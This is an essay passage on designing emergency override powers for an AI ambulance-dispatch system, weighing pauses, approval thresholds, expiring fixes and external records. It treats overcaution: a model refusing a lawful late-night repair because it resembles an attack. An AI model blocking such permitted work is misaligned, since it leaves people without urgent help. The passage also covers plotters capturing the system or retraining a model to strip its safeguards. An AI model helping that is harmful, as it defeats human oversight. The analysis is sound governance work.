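Suppose a city uses an AI system to direct its ambulances. One night it starts sending crews to a hospital that has closed. Changing one line of its instructions would fix the problem, but any change needs approval from nine of twelve approvers, and that many can't meet until morning.

If the emergency power allows only a pause, nobody can use it to change whom the system serves. During a pause, the dispatchers would have to direct the ambulances themselves, which may be safe if they still know how. A pause would be much more dangerous in a city that had dismissed its dispatchers because the AI system worked so well. Organisations that rely on pausing therefore need to keep paying people who can do the work without the system, even when it is running well.

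Another safeguard is to have someone independent, such as a judge or regulator, confirm that there is an emergency. This makes the power much harder to abuse, provided that the city's leaders can't dismiss that person. But the ambulances would keep driving to the wrong hospital until the review was finished. Article 5 of the EU AI Act suggests a compromise, in which officials may act at once but have to ask for permission within 24 hours. This is reasonable for a small change to instructions but reckless for retraining a model, since the new version could do a great deal of harm in a day.

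The emergency change could also expire, with the system automatically returning to the last approved version. A captured system would then recover even if the plotters stopped the approvers from meeting. But in this example the last approved version has the fault. Under the 9-of-12 rule from the earlier worked example, the approvers would fail to confirm a good repair about 20 per cent of the time, and ambulances would again be sent to the closed hospital.

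Letting seven of the twelve approvers confirm an emergency repair would reduce the failure rate to about 2 per cent. The lower threshold should apply only to the exact change they have examined. When the repair expires, the system could either return automatically to its previous state or pause. An automatic return can't undo what the altered system did in the meantime, such as copying private records.

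A bar on permanent changes would stop people from deleting the old version or retraining the model during the emergency. It should also protect the approval rule, as Poland's constitution protects its emergency laws. Otherwise, plotters could use a short emergency to remove the approvers permanently. The city could still correct the ambulance instructions, but it might have to wait to repair dangerous faults in the weights, which new instructions may not fix reliably.

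Keeping a record outside the organisation is the least burdensome safeguard. Each change could be sent automatically to a regulator, with the names of those who approved it, which would take almost no time in an emergency. Publishing the details at once could help attackers if the change fixed a security flaw that other cities still had, so the regulator could keep the record private until those cities had fixed it too. As with break-glass access in hospitals, a record deters people only if whoever reads it can act on it.

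Developers can also train models to be suspicious of claimed emergencies. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. It asks Claude to be sceptical when people invoke urgency or special authority, and often to treat such appeals as a reason to report a concern. It also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, partly because such attempts used to need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who could refuse.

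This could stop someone from using an unaltered model in a plot. It is much weaker against someone who can retrain the model, because they can try to remove its suspicion. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but Claude may not behave that way under pressure. It applies to the company's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

A model that will refuse unlawful orders may sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake, and so block a legitimate repair. If the city's engineers ask it at 3 a.m. to help rewrite the ambulance instructions, their message may look just like an attacker's. Asking them for confirmation would take a few minutes, but refusing outright could lead to deaths. The Pentagon feared something similar from Claude in a military operation, and the D.C. Circuit majority found that fear reasonable.

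For the ambulances, the city could let any three approvers correct the instructions for 24 hours, with a record sent immediately to an outside regulator. Retraining the model or changing the approval rule would still need nine. Three corrupt approvers could do real damage in a day, so the power should cover only ambulance routes and not, for example, access to patients' records. A repair that needed retraining would have to wait, and until then the three could only pause the system and let the dispatchers take over.
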